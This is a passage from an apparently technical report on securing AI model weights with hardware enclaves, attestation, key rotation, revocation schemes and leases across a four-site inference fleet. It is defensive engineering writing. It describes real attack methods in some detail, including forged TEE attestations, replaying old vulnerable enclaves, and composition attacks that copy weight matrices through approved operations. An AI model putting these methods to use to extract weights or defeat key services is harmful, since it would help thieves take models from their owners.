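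Old versions of the enclave program are also dangerous because their signatures remain valid. Suppose the owner replaces a flawed version but leaves its measurement on the approved list. An attacker can start the old version, exploit the flaw, and take the weight key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

Firmware has the same problem. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* reports a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor behind AMD's confidential virtual machines. AMD released fixes for several server processors on 2 December 2025, although it considers physical attacks outside the scope of its protection. A key service that still accepted the earlier firmware would release keys to machines without the fix. AMD lists a platform-information bit for the fixed versions, which presumably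 lets a verifier confirm that a machine has the update.

### Forged evidence

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises an attack that the researchers made public in October 2025. With physical access to a server that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, they extracted a key that underlies the attestations of its Intel processor. They could then sign false attestations for machines that had no TEE protection.

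The equipment, much of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000, and the researchers say a hobbyist could build it. Earlier work had put the cost of similar equipment at around $170,000. The researchers also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on one of AMD's newest server processors.

Chuang and colleagues extended the attack to NVIDIA's accelerators. They passed NVIDIA's attestation while running the workload without a TEE by presenting an attestation from an accelerator in another computer as their own. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* quotes their explanation that NVIDIA's scheme relies on the confidential virtual machine as its anchor of trust. Someone who used this method against a weight-key service would receive the key in ordinary memory and could copy it.

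The processor makers do not plan to change their position. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) still treats physical attacks of this type as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel says a microcode update cannot fix the memory encryption in current processors. NVIDIA's trust model for its reference architecture also excludes physical attacks.

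A register of approved processors offers some protection against forged evidence. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors known to be in physically secure places, and some blockchain projects are adopting this approach. If thieves bought a server and extracted its key, the Frankfurt HSM would reject evidence forged with it because that server's processor would not be on the register.

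The register does not help if thieves extract the key from a listed processor. Guards and cameras make this difficult in the owner's building, but a customer who keeps the listed servers on their own premises can work on them undisturbed. A weight-key scheme that relies on these processors therefore cannot keep the model from a determined customer.

A single-TEE design should withstand this attack better. The key service would encrypt the weight key for a public key that the accelerator had signed, so forged evidence from the processor would not be enough. The thief would have to extract the accelerator's secret or find a flaw in the accelerator.

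Some attacks don't require physical access. *Fabricked* (2026) describes a way for a malicious host to forge attestation reports on AMD processors and run a confidential virtual machine in debug mode without detection. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that the attack worked every time and needed only software. A cloud operator's administrators could therefore attempt it remotely, on servers already on the register. Physical security would not stop them, so the owner would have to rely on fixes to the processor's software and refuse any machine that lacks those fixes.

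### Testing enrolment

The owner should test the key service before giving it real weight keys. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* begins with a test in which an approved virtual machine should receive a harmless sample key. In most of the other tests, the tester makes a deliberate change and confirms that the service withholds the key. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires such tests to "fail closed", meaning that the service refuses the key whenever a check fails or cannot finish.

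NVIDIA's release procedure requires the verifier to reject revoked certificates and replayed documents, but its list of acceptance tests does not include a test for either. The last five tests in this table were added for the four-site example.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Start an approved machine | The service releases the sample key and logs the decision |
| Alter the virtual machine's image | Refusal, with the unexpected measurement in the log |
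| Change a launch setting, such as the number of processors | Refusal |
| Turn off the accelerator's confidential mode | Refusal |
| Let the attestation certificates or supporting data expire | Refusal before the service unwraps any key |
| Try to log in to the running machine or attach a debugger | The attempt fails and exposes no key |
| Present a revoked certificate | Refusal |
| Replay the document from an earlier successful request | Refusal, because the random number is out of date |
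| Present a genuine accelerator that is not on the register | Refusal |
| Run firmware one version below the minimum | Refusal |
| Send a wrapped key labelled for another server's shard | Refusal after the service reads the label |

Testers should change only one thing at a time. If they replay an old document from a server whose certificate has also expired, a refusal does not show that the freshness check works. The log should give the reason for each refusal so that testers can confirm the intended check caused it.

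Testers can check revocation on a separate copy of the key service that trusts a test certificate authority. They can issue a certificate from that authority and then revoke it, since the owner cannot ask NVIDIA to revoke a working chip's certificate for practice. They should also disconnect the service from NVIDIA's revocation server and request a key. If the service releases one, an attacker with a revoked chip could get a key by blocking that connection.

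## Rotating and revoking keys across a running fleet

Once Frankfurt's accelerators are running the model, the owner still has to change keys on schedule, introduce new versions, retire hardware and respond to thefts. Nobody appears to have published procedures for doing this with model weights. The four below adapt military procedures to the four-site example, where each site's 4,096 accelerators run 32 copies of a model split into 128 shards.

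### A scheduled change of KEK

Frankfurt's site KEK lasts three months. To replace it, the owner rewraps the site's 128 weight keys and leaves the encrypted model alone:

1. The owner's HSM generates a new site KEK, and a courier carries it to Frankfurt in tamper-resistant hardware. Two staff members load it into the Frankfurt HSM, which keeps the old KEK for now.
2. The owner's HSM wraps the 128 weight keys under the new KEK and sends the packets to Frankfurt.
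3. The Frankfurt HSM unwraps the old and new packets and confirms that they contain the same 128 keys. A spare accelerator then loads one shard to test the whole path.
4. Frankfurt deletes the old packets, including those in backups. Both HSMs zeroize the old KEK and log the erasure.

Replacing the site KEK does not affect the running accelerators because none of them holds it, just as a new Z-key did not affect the telephones in the field network. If step 3 fails, the site keeps using the old KEK while staff look for the fault.

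### A new model version

When release 8 replaces release 7, it gets its own release KEK and 512 new weight keys, and the owner encrypts all four terabytes from scratch rather than rewrapping existing keys. The files and wrapped keys can arrive days early, much as the Army's switches received a new key in a reserve location before activating it. The Frankfurt HSM does not release the keys until the starting date.

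Frankfurt then converts its 32 copies one at a time. The scheduler stops sending requests to the first copy and lets it finish those in progress. The copy's 128 accelerators zeroize their old keys, clear the old weights from memory, attest again and request the keys for release 8. Staff send test prompts and compare the answers with those the owner recorded earlier. If each copy takes ten minutes, the conversion takes 5 hours and 20 minutes, and the site loses about 3% of its capacity during that time.

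The owner may want to keep release 7 for a couple of weeks in case the new version has a serious fault. During that time, the HSM should release the old keys only if two authorised people approve, because an attacker might prefer a version with weaker safeguards. Afterwards, the owner zeroizes the old release KEK, its backup and the old weight keys, and deletes the wrapped packets and encrypted files. A request for a release 7 key should then fail at every site.

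### An accelerator leaves for repair or sale

Suppose an accelerator that runs shard 41 develops a fault:

1. The scheduler assigns shard 41 to a spare.
2. The faulty accelerator zeroizes its weight key and device key, clears its memory and, if the hardware supports it, signs a report that it has done so.
3. The owner removes the accelerator's certificate from the register of approved chips.
4. Two staff members check the serial number, disconnect the accelerator and record where it goes.

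If the accelerator confirms the erasure, the owner doesn't need to rewrap or re-encrypt anything. Step 3 is still necessary because erasing the memory doesn't remove the secret that the manufacturer burned into the chip. Without that step, the Frankfurt HSM would still trust the chip after the accelerator was sold second-hand. An accelerator that comes back from repair has to enrol again.

A dead accelerator cannot confirm that it has erased its keys. Its memory normally loses its contents without power, but staff may be unable to tell whether the fault left a key elsewhere in the device. The owner can destroy the chip, or assume that the key for shard 41 in Frankfurt has leaked and replace that key. Encrypting the 8 GB shard under a new key takes about four seconds at two gigabytes a second. The owner then deletes the old file, and the other accelerators that run shard 41 receive the new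 key when they next load the shard.

### A suspected compromise

The order of the steps matters most after a suspected theft, because a new key delivered under a stolen one is also stolen.

1. The Frankfurt HSM stops releasing every key that the intruder may have reached. Staff save the logs before erasing anything.
2. The owner uses the HSM's release records to list the keys that may have leaked, and checks network and storage logs for signs that encrypted files left too.
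3. Staff rebuild the suspect servers from a clean copy of the software and enrol them again.
4. The owner replaces any exposed KEK, sending the new one by courier, and only then generates new weight keys.
5. The owner re-encrypts the affected shards, wraps the new weight keys under KEKs that the thief does not have, and tests that the model loads.
6. Both ends zeroize the old keys and delete the old ciphertext. A second person searches the backups for surviving copies, and a tester confirms that the HSM rejects the old packets.

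If the intruder reached one server with eight accelerators, the owner has to re-encrypt eight shards, or 64 GB, which takes about half a minute. If the intruder took Frankfurt's site KEK and may have the packets wrapped under it, the owner has to re-encrypt the site's whole terabyte. Either way, the investigation will take much longer than the encryption. If it finds that the intruder also has the matching ciphertext, new keys cannot protect the weights already stolen.

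Running copies of the model can continue without new keys, so the owner can keep them in service during the investigation unless the intruder may still have access to their servers.

### When a cipher weakens

A flaw in an encryption method can expose every key ever sent with it. On 2 December 2026, the NSA called for the move to post-quantum (quantum-resistant) encryption to speed up immediately. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that put existing systems at risk. The NSA did not name the companies or the algorithms. It warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

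US agencies also said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) tries to work out from the NSA's wording which methods it was worried about. He concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that ML-KEM is unaffected.

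If Valsorda is right, an owner who delivered weight keys using only these curves should assume that anyone who recorded the deliveries can eventually read them. The owner would first have to change the delivery method, then issue new weight keys, re-encrypt the model and delete the old files. The four-site example avoids this because it uses ML-KEM inside each site and couriers for the site KEKs.

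Attestation signatures may be harder to fix. Sabin reports an NSA warning that some equipment keeps the same cryptographic protections for its entire working life. If someone breaks a signature method built into an accelerator chip, the owner may have to replace the chip. With a record of which algorithm protects each key and attestation, the owner would at least know what to replace first.

### Removing one device from a group

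When an enemy captures one of many radios that share a traffic key, the network has to send the others a new key that the captured radio cannot decrypt. The simplest method is to wrap the new key under each remaining radio's own KEK, which takes *n* − 1 wraps for a group of *n* radios.

In *Key Management for Multicast* (1999), Wallner, Harder and Agee of the NSA describe a more efficient method called a key tree. One of their examples is a war game with more than 1,000 participants, where the organisers might have to add or drop someone within a second.

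Take 16 devices, arranged like the players in a knockout tournament. Each device has its own KEK. Each pair also shares a key, as does each group of four and each group of eight, and all 16 share the group key. A device therefore stores five keys. To remove device 11, the server replaces the four shared keys that it knows, starting with the smallest group:

1. The server sends a new pair key to device 12, wrapped under device 12's own KEK. This takes one wrap.
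2. It wraps a new key for the group of four under the new pair key, for device 12, and under the pair key that devices 9 and 10 already share. This takes two wraps.
3. It wraps a new key for the group of eight under the new key from step 2 and under the key that devices 13 to 16 share. This takes two wraps.
4. It wraps a new group key under the new key from step 3 and under the key that devices 1 to 8 share. This takes two wraps.

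The server needs seven wraps instead of 15. Device 11 can read none of them, even with the help of devices removed earlier. In a group of *n* devices, where *n* is a power of two, removing one takes

2 log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) − 1

wraps. If all 16,384 accelerators in the four-site example shared one key, the owner would need 27 wraps instead of 16,383. At 40 bytes each, that is about 1 kB instead of 655 kB.

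This saving is large on a radio channel. The standard police channel in the United States carries 9,600 bits a second, so sending 655 kB would take at least nine minutes, during which nobody could talk. The tree's messages would take about a second. But a 100-gigabit-per-second data-centre link could send the full 655 kB in about a twentieth of a millisecond.

In the example, each weight key serves only 32 accelerators, so removing one requires 31 new wraps, or nine with a tree. Even with the largest version of ML-KEM, the 31 packets total only about 50 kB. The owner also has to re-encrypt an 8 GB shard and check 31 attestations, and a tree reduces neither task. A tree would weaken the design, because each accelerator would have to keep its tree keys between loadings, losing the forward secrecy that a fresh device key provides.

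### Devices that miss a message

A key tree works only if each device receives every change that affects it. If device 12 is switched off when the server sends the new pair key, it cannot unwrap the keys that follow. Wallner and colleagues warn that this dependence on earlier messages could cause delays on a slow or noisy network.

**Subset difference** solves this problem. Naor, Naor and Lotspiech designed it for devices that cannot update their keys and so must rely on what they received at the start and on the current message (*Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers*, 2001). Lotspiech gives disc players as an example, and the media key block on Blu-ray discs uses the method.

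The devices again sit at the bottom of a tree. The server divides the remaining trusted devices into sets and wraps the new key once for each set. Each set contains every device under one point in the tree except those under a lower point. To exclude device 11, the server uses one set, "all 16 except device 11". To exclude devices 3 and 11, it uses two, "devices 1 to 8 except 3" and "devices 9 to 16 except 11". Excluding *r* devices takes at most 2*r* − 1 wraps, however large the group is.

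Each device needs a key for every set that might include it. With 16,384 devices, that would mean storing 65,400 keys. Instead, the device stores a smaller number of secret values, called labels, and calculates the keys from them when it needs them. The number of labels is

½(log<sub>2</sub> *n*)² + ½ log<sub>2</sub> *n* + 1

or 106 for 16,384 devices. No device can calculate the key of a set that excludes it.

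| Method | Keys or labels stored by each of 16,384 devices | Wraps to remove one of 16,384 | Wraps to remove one of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate KEKs | 2 | 16,383 | 31 |
| Key tree | 15 | 27 | 9 |
| Subset difference | 106 | 1 | 1 |

An accelerator in a connected data centre gains little from this, because it requests a key whenever it loads the weights and so receives the current one even if it was off last week. Subset difference might suit a customer's site with no outside connection, where each release arrives on a drive with its wrapped keys. The owner could exclude every accelerator lost or sold since the previous release. But nobody would check an accelerator's attestation before it unwrapped the key, and, as with discs, stolen labels would still open earlier releases.

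### Police radios that fell back to plain speech

The best evidence on how remote rekeying works in practice comes from police radio, and it is discouraging. American police and other public-safety agencies use digital radios built to a set of standards called Project 25 (P25). Encryption is optional, and technicians can load keys by cable or send them by over-the-air rekeying (OTAR).

For *Why (Special Agent) Johnny (Still) Can't Encrypt*, Clark, Goodspeed and colleagues (2011) listened to federal law-enforcement radio in two American metropolitan areas for two years, using receivers that are popular with hobbyists and cost about $1,000 each. After several months, they had identified 114 frequencies in one city and 109 in the other that agents used for surveillance and other sensitive work. All of the systems could encrypt, and most traffic on each frequency was encrypted. The researchers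 then recorded the unencrypted transmissions, sampled them each day, and discarded radio tests and other harmless messages.

From March to May 2011, they intercepted an average of 23 minutes of sensitive unencrypted speech per city per day, with daily amounts ranging from less than a minute to several hours. The agents gave away the names of informants, descriptions of undercover officers and plans for arrests.

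The causes fell into three roughly equal groups. In the first, one or more agents had accidentally switched off encryption while the rest of the group still used it. In the second, the whole group was unencrypted but believed it was encrypted. In the third, somebody without the current key asked everyone to switch off encryption so they could take part. Clark and colleagues attribute many of these missing keys to expiry and to failures of OTAR. Some agencies changed keys every week or month, and each time some users missed the change. Agents in the field could not create a temporary key or give one to a colleague.

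The researchers' advice for radio managers, *P25 Security Mitigation Guide* (Blaze, Clark and colleagues, 2011), attributes about half of the unencrypted transmissions, rather than a third, to missing or expired keys, and calls OTAR unreliable in practice. The researchers recommend loading a small set of long-lived keys and changing them only when a radio is lost or stolen. They think frequent changes make sense for armies, because enemies capture their radios, but that captured radios are not a significant threat to police.

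The study could not measure what share of sensitive conversations leaked, because the researchers could not listen to encrypted traffic. It also did not compare agencies that changed keys often with agencies that rarely did. But the researchers heard agents explain on air that they lacked a key, which is direct evidence that rekeying had failed.

Later evidence is thin. Nextgov's *Encrypted Federal Radios Can Be as Revealing as Police Scanners* (2013) repeated the 2011 findings and named one exception, the Postal Inspection Service, whose traffic was almost always encrypted. The abstract of a follow-up talk, InfoconDB's *its 2019 and special agent johnny still cant encrypt* (2019), reports "lots of sensitive clear traffic" on federal systems but gives no figures.

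For model weights, the study supports long-lived weight keys that the owner replaces only for a reason, such as a new release or a suspected leak. Changing the site KEK every quarter is less risky than rekeying thousands of radios, because it involves one HSM per site and the old KEK stays available until the new one works. An owner whose accelerators are on customers' premises is in a position more like the army's than the police's, because a customer can seize the hardware. But a new weight key gives little protection against a customer whose accelerators will soon receive it.

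### Failing open and failing closed

A system **fails open** if it keeps working without protection when something goes wrong, and **fails closed** if it stops. The P25 radios failed open because they played unencrypted speech even when set to encrypt their own transmissions, so a group could talk normally while one member transmitted without encryption. In *Why (special agent) Johnny (still) Can't Encrypt*, a blog post about the study, Blaze points out that the sender's radio makes all the security decisions without negotiating with the receiver, so the receiver cannot reject them.

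An attacker can exploit a system that fails open. Clark and colleagues turned a $15 toy into a jammer that blocked P25 speech by transmitting only 3.7% of the time. Such a jammer could block encrypted messages and let unencrypted ones through. The agents would probably conclude that their encryption had broken down again and switch it off.

Managers can make the radios fail closed. Blaze and colleagues suggest giving encrypted and unencrypted channels different access codes, so that a radio on one cannot receive the other. A later software update lets some Motorola radios ignore unencrypted traffic. But in an emergency, an officer without the key might be unable to reach anyone.

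An accelerator without a weight key cannot run the model, so it fails closed by default. The system fails open only if someone has provided a way round the encryption, such as an unencrypted copy of the model on a disk or a switch that turns off attestation. Staff will be tempted to create one during a long outage. Like the jammer, an attacker could cause an outage to encourage this, by flooding the key service with requests.

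Failing closed reduces an inference service's capacity during an outage. Copies that are already running continue when the key service goes down, but they cannot restart after a fault. If each accelerator fails once every five years on average, Frankfurt's 4,096 accelerators will have about two failures a day, and each failure stops a whole copy until a spare can load the missing shard. A day-long outage of the key service would therefore stop about two of the site's 32 copies, or 7% of its capacity.

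A longer outage could close the site. For the other three sites to take over its users, all four must normally leave a quarter of their capacity idle. That is expensive, but the owner can recover from lost service, whereas one unencrypted copy left on a disk can expose the whole model permanently. A customer such as a hospital may see this differently, and should have another way to work when the model is unavailable.

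### Key leases

A **key lease** lets an accelerator use a weight key for a limited time. Before the lease ends, the accelerator must attest again and request a renewal. If the key service refuses or does not answer, the accelerator erases the key when the lease ends. It must also clear the decrypted weights and stop the model, because the model can keep running without the key once the shard is loaded.

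Suppose a lease lasts 24 hours and each accelerator renews it after 12. The 4,096 accelerators in Frankfurt then make about one request every ten seconds, which is a light load. If the owner decides to shut out an accelerator, it can keep running for up to 24 hours. The key service can be down for 12 hours before any lease runs out. A shorter lease shuts out a device sooner but leaves less time to repair the key service.

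The timing of renewals affects how quickly a site loses its copies of the model when the key service is down. Each copy runs on 128 accelerators and stops when the first of their leases expires. If the accelerators renew at random times, that would happen, on average, less than six minutes after the outage reaches 12 hours, so Frankfurt would lose almost all its copies at about the same time. If the 128 accelerators in a copy renew together, and different copies renew at different times, the site would lose one copy about every 22 minutes from the 12-hour mark and keep some until nearly 24 hours into the outage.

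The benefit of refusing a renewal depends on who controls the accelerator. An accelerator that works as designed stops when its current authorisation expires, even if nobody can reach it over the network. Refusing renewal is therefore useful when staff have forgotten a machine or a customer's contract has ended.

A thief who unplugs an accelerator normally loses the key and the weights when the power cuts out, and the HSM will not release the key again. If the thief keeps the accelerator running, the lease limits how long they can use the model. The lease does not help if they extract the key or the weights before it ends.

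A dishonest operator controls the host and could set its clock back, so the accelerator should measure the lease with an internal timer. Refusing the renewal ends the operator's use of the model unless they can break the accelerator's protection. An operator who can break it needs only one valid lease to copy the weights, and may have done so before the owner has a reason to refuse.

### Erasing keys from a distance

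The owner could also send a command to zeroize the key before the lease ends. This works only if the accelerator is switched on, receives the command and carries it out. A thief can disconnect the network cable, and an operator can block the message. If no reply comes, the owner cannot tell whether the accelerator has erased the key, lost its connection or been taken by someone else.

A signed reply is better evidence that an accelerator has erased a key. The accelerator's secure component signs the reply after erasing the key and includes a fresh random number from the owner, as in attestation. The signature shows that the component has erased its own copy, but an attacker may have made another one earlier. A lease is the safer default because the accelerator erases the key if it receives no renewal. An erase command is still useful because it can remove the key before the lease expires.

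Tamper-triggered hardware can erase keys without a network or the operator's cooperation. Some HSMs have sensors that detect when someone opens or drills into the case, and a battery that lets them erase their keys even when unplugged. This works only if the sensors detect the attack, and they can also go off by mistake. A false alarm in an accelerator would stop one copy of the model until the accelerator had enrolled again or a spare had loaded its shard. A false alarm in Frankfurt's only HSM would erase the site KEK, and the site could not load any more weights until a courier brought a new one. Frankfurt therefore needs a second HSM, which doubles the number of devices holding a key to the whole model.

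## What a general-purpose accelerator exposes once the weights are decrypted

An accelerator decrypts its whole shard of the weights when it loads the model, then holds the decrypted weights in memory for as long as the service runs, often for weeks. Zeroizing the weight key after loading does not help much, because a thief who can read the memory no longer needs the key. A military cipher device, by contrast, has the one fixed job of encrypting the traffic that passes through it, and it stores none of that traffic, so an enemy who captures a Vinson radio finds keys but no past conversations.

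Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) note in *CloakLM* that the weights stay unchanged in memory while a service may answer millions of requests. An attacker can therefore return to the same data repeatedly and piece together partial copies. The accelerator also runs programs that other people supply and depends on a host server to send it work.

### Does NVIDIA encrypt the accelerator's memory?

Large accelerators keep the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the processor. Researchers disagree about whether NVIDIA encrypts this memory.

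NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation accelerator, does not encrypt the data in its memory, even in confidential mode. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports this, citing an article by NVIDIA's own engineers. Confidential mode instead controls which programs and devices can read the memory.

Published accounts conflict on whether Blackwell, the generation after the H100, encrypts its memory. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100 fixes the H100's weaknesses, including unencrypted memory, but they cite no source for this and tested only H100s. Jain and colleagues write that both generations control access to HBM without encrypting its contents.

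The B200's HBM is probably unencrypted, judging by NVIDIA's own documents. Release notes from August 2025 state that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, which has its memory chips outside the processor's package, encrypts all traffic to that memory (NVIDIA, 2025). The entry for the B200, which has HBM, describes the same confidential mode in nearly the same words but omits that statement. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a white paper from the same month, leaves some doubt because it mentions keys that encrypt "GPU memories" without specifying which accelerators (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). An owner should plan for unencrypted HBM unless NVIDIA confirms otherwise.

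For Rubin, the newest of the three generations, NVIDIA promises to secure data "at rest, in transit, and in use". NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* adds that a rack of 72 Rubin accelerators "protects" the accelerators' memory. Both phrases could refer to either encryption or access control.

| Accelerator | Main memory in confidential mode | Links between accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | Unencrypted | Unencrypted |
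| B200 (Blackwell) | Probably unencrypted | Encrypted |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | Encrypted | Not supported in August 2025 (one accelerator per virtual machine) |
| Rubin | Protected, by an unspecified method | Inside the protected domain, across 72 accelerators |

Jain and colleagues argue that encrypting HBM would slow every memory access too much. Rubin can read its memory at up to 22 terabytes a second, and a server processor core encrypts about 14 gigabytes a second, so keeping up would take nearly 1,600 cores. Dedicated circuits are much faster than processor cores, though, and the RTX PRO 6000 shows that NVIDIA can build them, at least for slower memory.

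How much the missing encryption matters depends on the attacker. Access control should stop a host administrator from reading the weights with software, but it does not stop someone who probes the memory directly or gets round the firmware. Gu and colleagues point out that reaching HBM means cutting open a densely packed chip, which will quite likely destroy it. Unencrypted HBM may therefore be harder to steal from than a server processor's main memory, which is encrypted but sits on removable modules. Those modules made the forged attestations of 2025 cheap to produce.

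### Scrambling the weights in memory

An attacker can usually make sense of a raw copy of an accelerator's memory, even though it contains no labels. Jain and colleagues explain that the standard software for running models puts the weights in large unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable order. An attacker can work out from the bytes alone where each layer begins and what shape it has.

Their CloakLM software removes these clues. It shuffles the order of the layers and the pieces within them, and scatters the pieces across physical memory, but the model's own programs can still access everything as usual. It also restricts spare capacity on the connection between the host and the accelerator, because an earlier attack called TunnelS used its idle moments to copy memory without interrupting the model. Jain and colleagues report almost no loss of speed.

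The map of where each piece went works much like a key, but it has to stay on the serving machine, and anyone who can read it can put the weights back in order. Jain and colleagues accept this risk and do not defend against an attacker who controls the serving machine's operating system. They say they aim to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy. CloakLM is most useful on machines without a confidential mode, and as an extra obstacle on machines that have one.

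### Links between chips

A server's processor exchanges data with its accelerators over a connection called PCIe. Jain and colleagues cite the Hermes attack, in which an observer on this connection reconstructed a neural network exactly from the traffic. In confidential mode, NVIDIA encrypts the connection with AES-GCM under a 256-bit session key, so an observer would record only ciphertext.

Accelerators exchange data over a fast link called NVLink. When eight Hopper accelerators work together in confidential mode, they leave this link unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts it for up to eight accelerators attached to one virtual machine. The link normally carries mostly intermediate results, which can reveal customers' data, but it may also carry weights if the software moves them between accelerators.

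Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software replaces session keys automatically. But NVIDIA's release notes from the same month list no support for automatic replacement on Blackwell, or on Hopper when eight accelerators work together. On those systems, a session key's cryptoperiod lasted until somebody restarted the virtual machine. NVIDIA warned that an attacker with administrator or physical access could collect ciphertext throughout that period and try to break it. If Hopper's eight-accelerator mode ran out of nonces, the application would crash.

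This is one place where the military practice of changing keys frequently also applies. Prompts and answers change constantly, as radio traffic does, so a new session key each week limits how much of them a thief can read with one stolen key. The operator could restart each copy of the model on a schedule and have the accelerators attest and renew their leases at the same time. Changing session keys protects the weights less, because the same weights cross PCIe each time a copy loads.

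### Permitted operations that leak the weights

The accelerator runs many small programs, called kernels, that multiply matrices, add numbers and move data. According to Thiergart and colleagues, both memory isolation and the checking of kernels on Blackwell depend on the TEE in the host's processor. An attacker who breaks into that TEE can supply a kernel that copies the weights out.

Approving every program in advance does not fully solve this. Suppose one layer of a model multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a matrix of weights *W*, and the host may run this operation on its own with any *x* it likes. It sends

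*x* = (1, 0, 0, …, 0)

and the result, *xW*, is the first row of *W*. Moving the 1 to the second place gives the second row. If the matrix has 10,000 rows, 10,000 multiplications copy out the whole matrix, and each of them is an ordinary, approved operation. A customer cannot do this through the normal service, because they can supply only text and receive only the model's final output. The danger comes from a host that can run the steps separately and read the results in between.

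Thiergart and colleagues define a **composition attack** as one that combines individually harmless operations to extract data. They find no defence against it in current accelerators, but suggest two. The accelerator's firmware could enforce an approved sequence of operations, so that a result can leave only at the end. Or programmers could fuse many operations into one large kernel and verify that it reveals no intermediate results, which needs no help from the chip maker but makes the software harder to write.

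A cipher device barely has this problem because its user cannot rearrange its internal steps. An accelerator's users need the freedom to rearrange them, since engineers constantly invent new models and faster ways to run them. An owner who serves one finished model can give up much of that freedom.

### Debugging and remote management

The tools that let engineers see inside an accelerator to find faults and make programs faster can also let an attacker steal data. In confidential mode, NVIDIA disables JTAG, a standard hardware interface for debugging chips, and the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing.

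Most servers also contain a small second computer, the baseboard management controller, that lets technicians restart or update the machine remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the consequences could be catastrophic if an attacker reached it. In confidential mode, Hopper and Blackwell accelerators therefore give the controller only basic information about their health.

NVIDIA provides a developer mode that keeps the encryption but turns the performance counters back on. An accelerator normally does not accept work until the attestation software or a user marks it as ready, but in developer mode it starts out marked as ready. Attestation fails in this mode, so the owner is safe as long as the key service requires a valid attestation.

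Engineers will have reasons to want an exception. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that confidential mode disabled the usual timers and profiling tools. To find the causes of slow performance, they had to switch on debugging and trace individual operations. The owner of a secret model could set aside a few machines for this work and load them with a public model of similar size.

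### Physical access, side channels and resale

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists the threats that its reference architecture for customers' premises does not protect against. The most important for the owner of the weights are physical attacks, side channels, flaws in the program that runs the model, and a corrupt administrator of the attestation or key service. The document also excludes a malicious virtual machine from the model's provider, which is more a danger to the customer, and the operator can still switch the service off.

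NVIDIA's statements about physical attacks differ. In the white paper, NVIDIA promises protection against "basic" attacks, such as a device that listens on the PCIe or memory connections, and excludes only sophisticated ones. The later reference architecture excludes all physical attacks. It is the safer guide, because attackers in 2025 used this kind of listening device on a server's memory.

A **side channel** reveals a secret indirectly, such as through the time a computation takes or the radio waves a chip gives off. Gu and colleagues cite research on side-channel attacks against NVIDIA accelerators that used electromagnetic emissions and the behaviour of caches, the small, fast memories close to the processor. They note that the attacker usually has to share the accelerator with the victim. Giving each accelerator to a single virtual machine removes many opportunities for attack, but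 an antenna next to the server could still pick up the chip's emissions.

The draft SL5 standard relies partly on the building to make up for weaknesses in the chips. It calls for the machines that hold the most sensitive models to be kept in shielded racks, inside rooms that block radio signals and filter the power supply. A laboratory can do this in its own data centre, but it has much less control over a server in a customer's basement.

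Resale is a smaller risk than thieves buying accelerators of the same type to practise on. An accelerator loses the weights and its session keys when it loses power, and the owner will have removed it from the register before selling it. A government can try to keep its cipher machines out of enemy hands, but anyone can buy an H100. Thieves can destroy twenty while learning to open the package, before they try it on one that is running the owner's model.

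### How much confidential mode slows a model down

Confidential mode now slows text generation so little that speed is a weak reason to leave it off, at least when the model fits in one server. On the H100, Chrapek and colleagues measured a 4% to 8% drop in tokens generated per second. Two sets of measurements on Blackwell showed similar or smaller losses.

Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, tested a server with two Intel processors and eight B200 accelerators in June 2026. They ran each workload twice on the same machine with the same disks, once with confidential mode on and once with it off. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports the company's own test on the newer B300, using Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, and between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests.

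| Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| One B200, well-configured software | Under 1% |
| Four B200s, model with 229 billion parameters | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, same model | About 3% |
| B300, prompts of 8,192 tokens | 1.0% to 3.6% |
| B300, prompts of 1,024 tokens | 2.0% to 7.5% |
| Eight B200s, training | 10% to 13% |
| One B200, standard software without fixes | 35% to 39% |

NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but the 14 results in its table average about 96%. Both companies sell or promote confidential computing, so an owner should repeat the test with their own model. Asad and Grunseid measured the effect on performance but did not check whether the protection works.

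The large loss in the last row comes from how the processor hands out work, while the calculations themselves run at full speed. Sending one kernel to a B200 takes about 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, because the command has to cross an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid built a test program that sends about 181 kernels to produce each token. The program took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode when it sent the kernels one at a time. When it recorded the whole sequence in advance and sent it as a single command, the slowdown fell to 4%.

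Encryption slows training more because the accelerators exchange far more data, all of it over encrypted links. Loading the weights is also slower, at about 10 GB a second for each accelerator. An 8 GB shard still loads in less than a second, so the delay should not discourage an operator from restarting machines to change their keys.

None of these tests covers a model spread over several servers, like the one in the four-site example, which needs 16 servers for each copy. Fast clusters use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards read an accelerator's memory directly. It did not work in NVIDIA's confidential modes in August 2025, so data had to pass through the host's processor. For H100 servers in the cloud, Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of about 3 gigabytes a second, compared with 40 normally.

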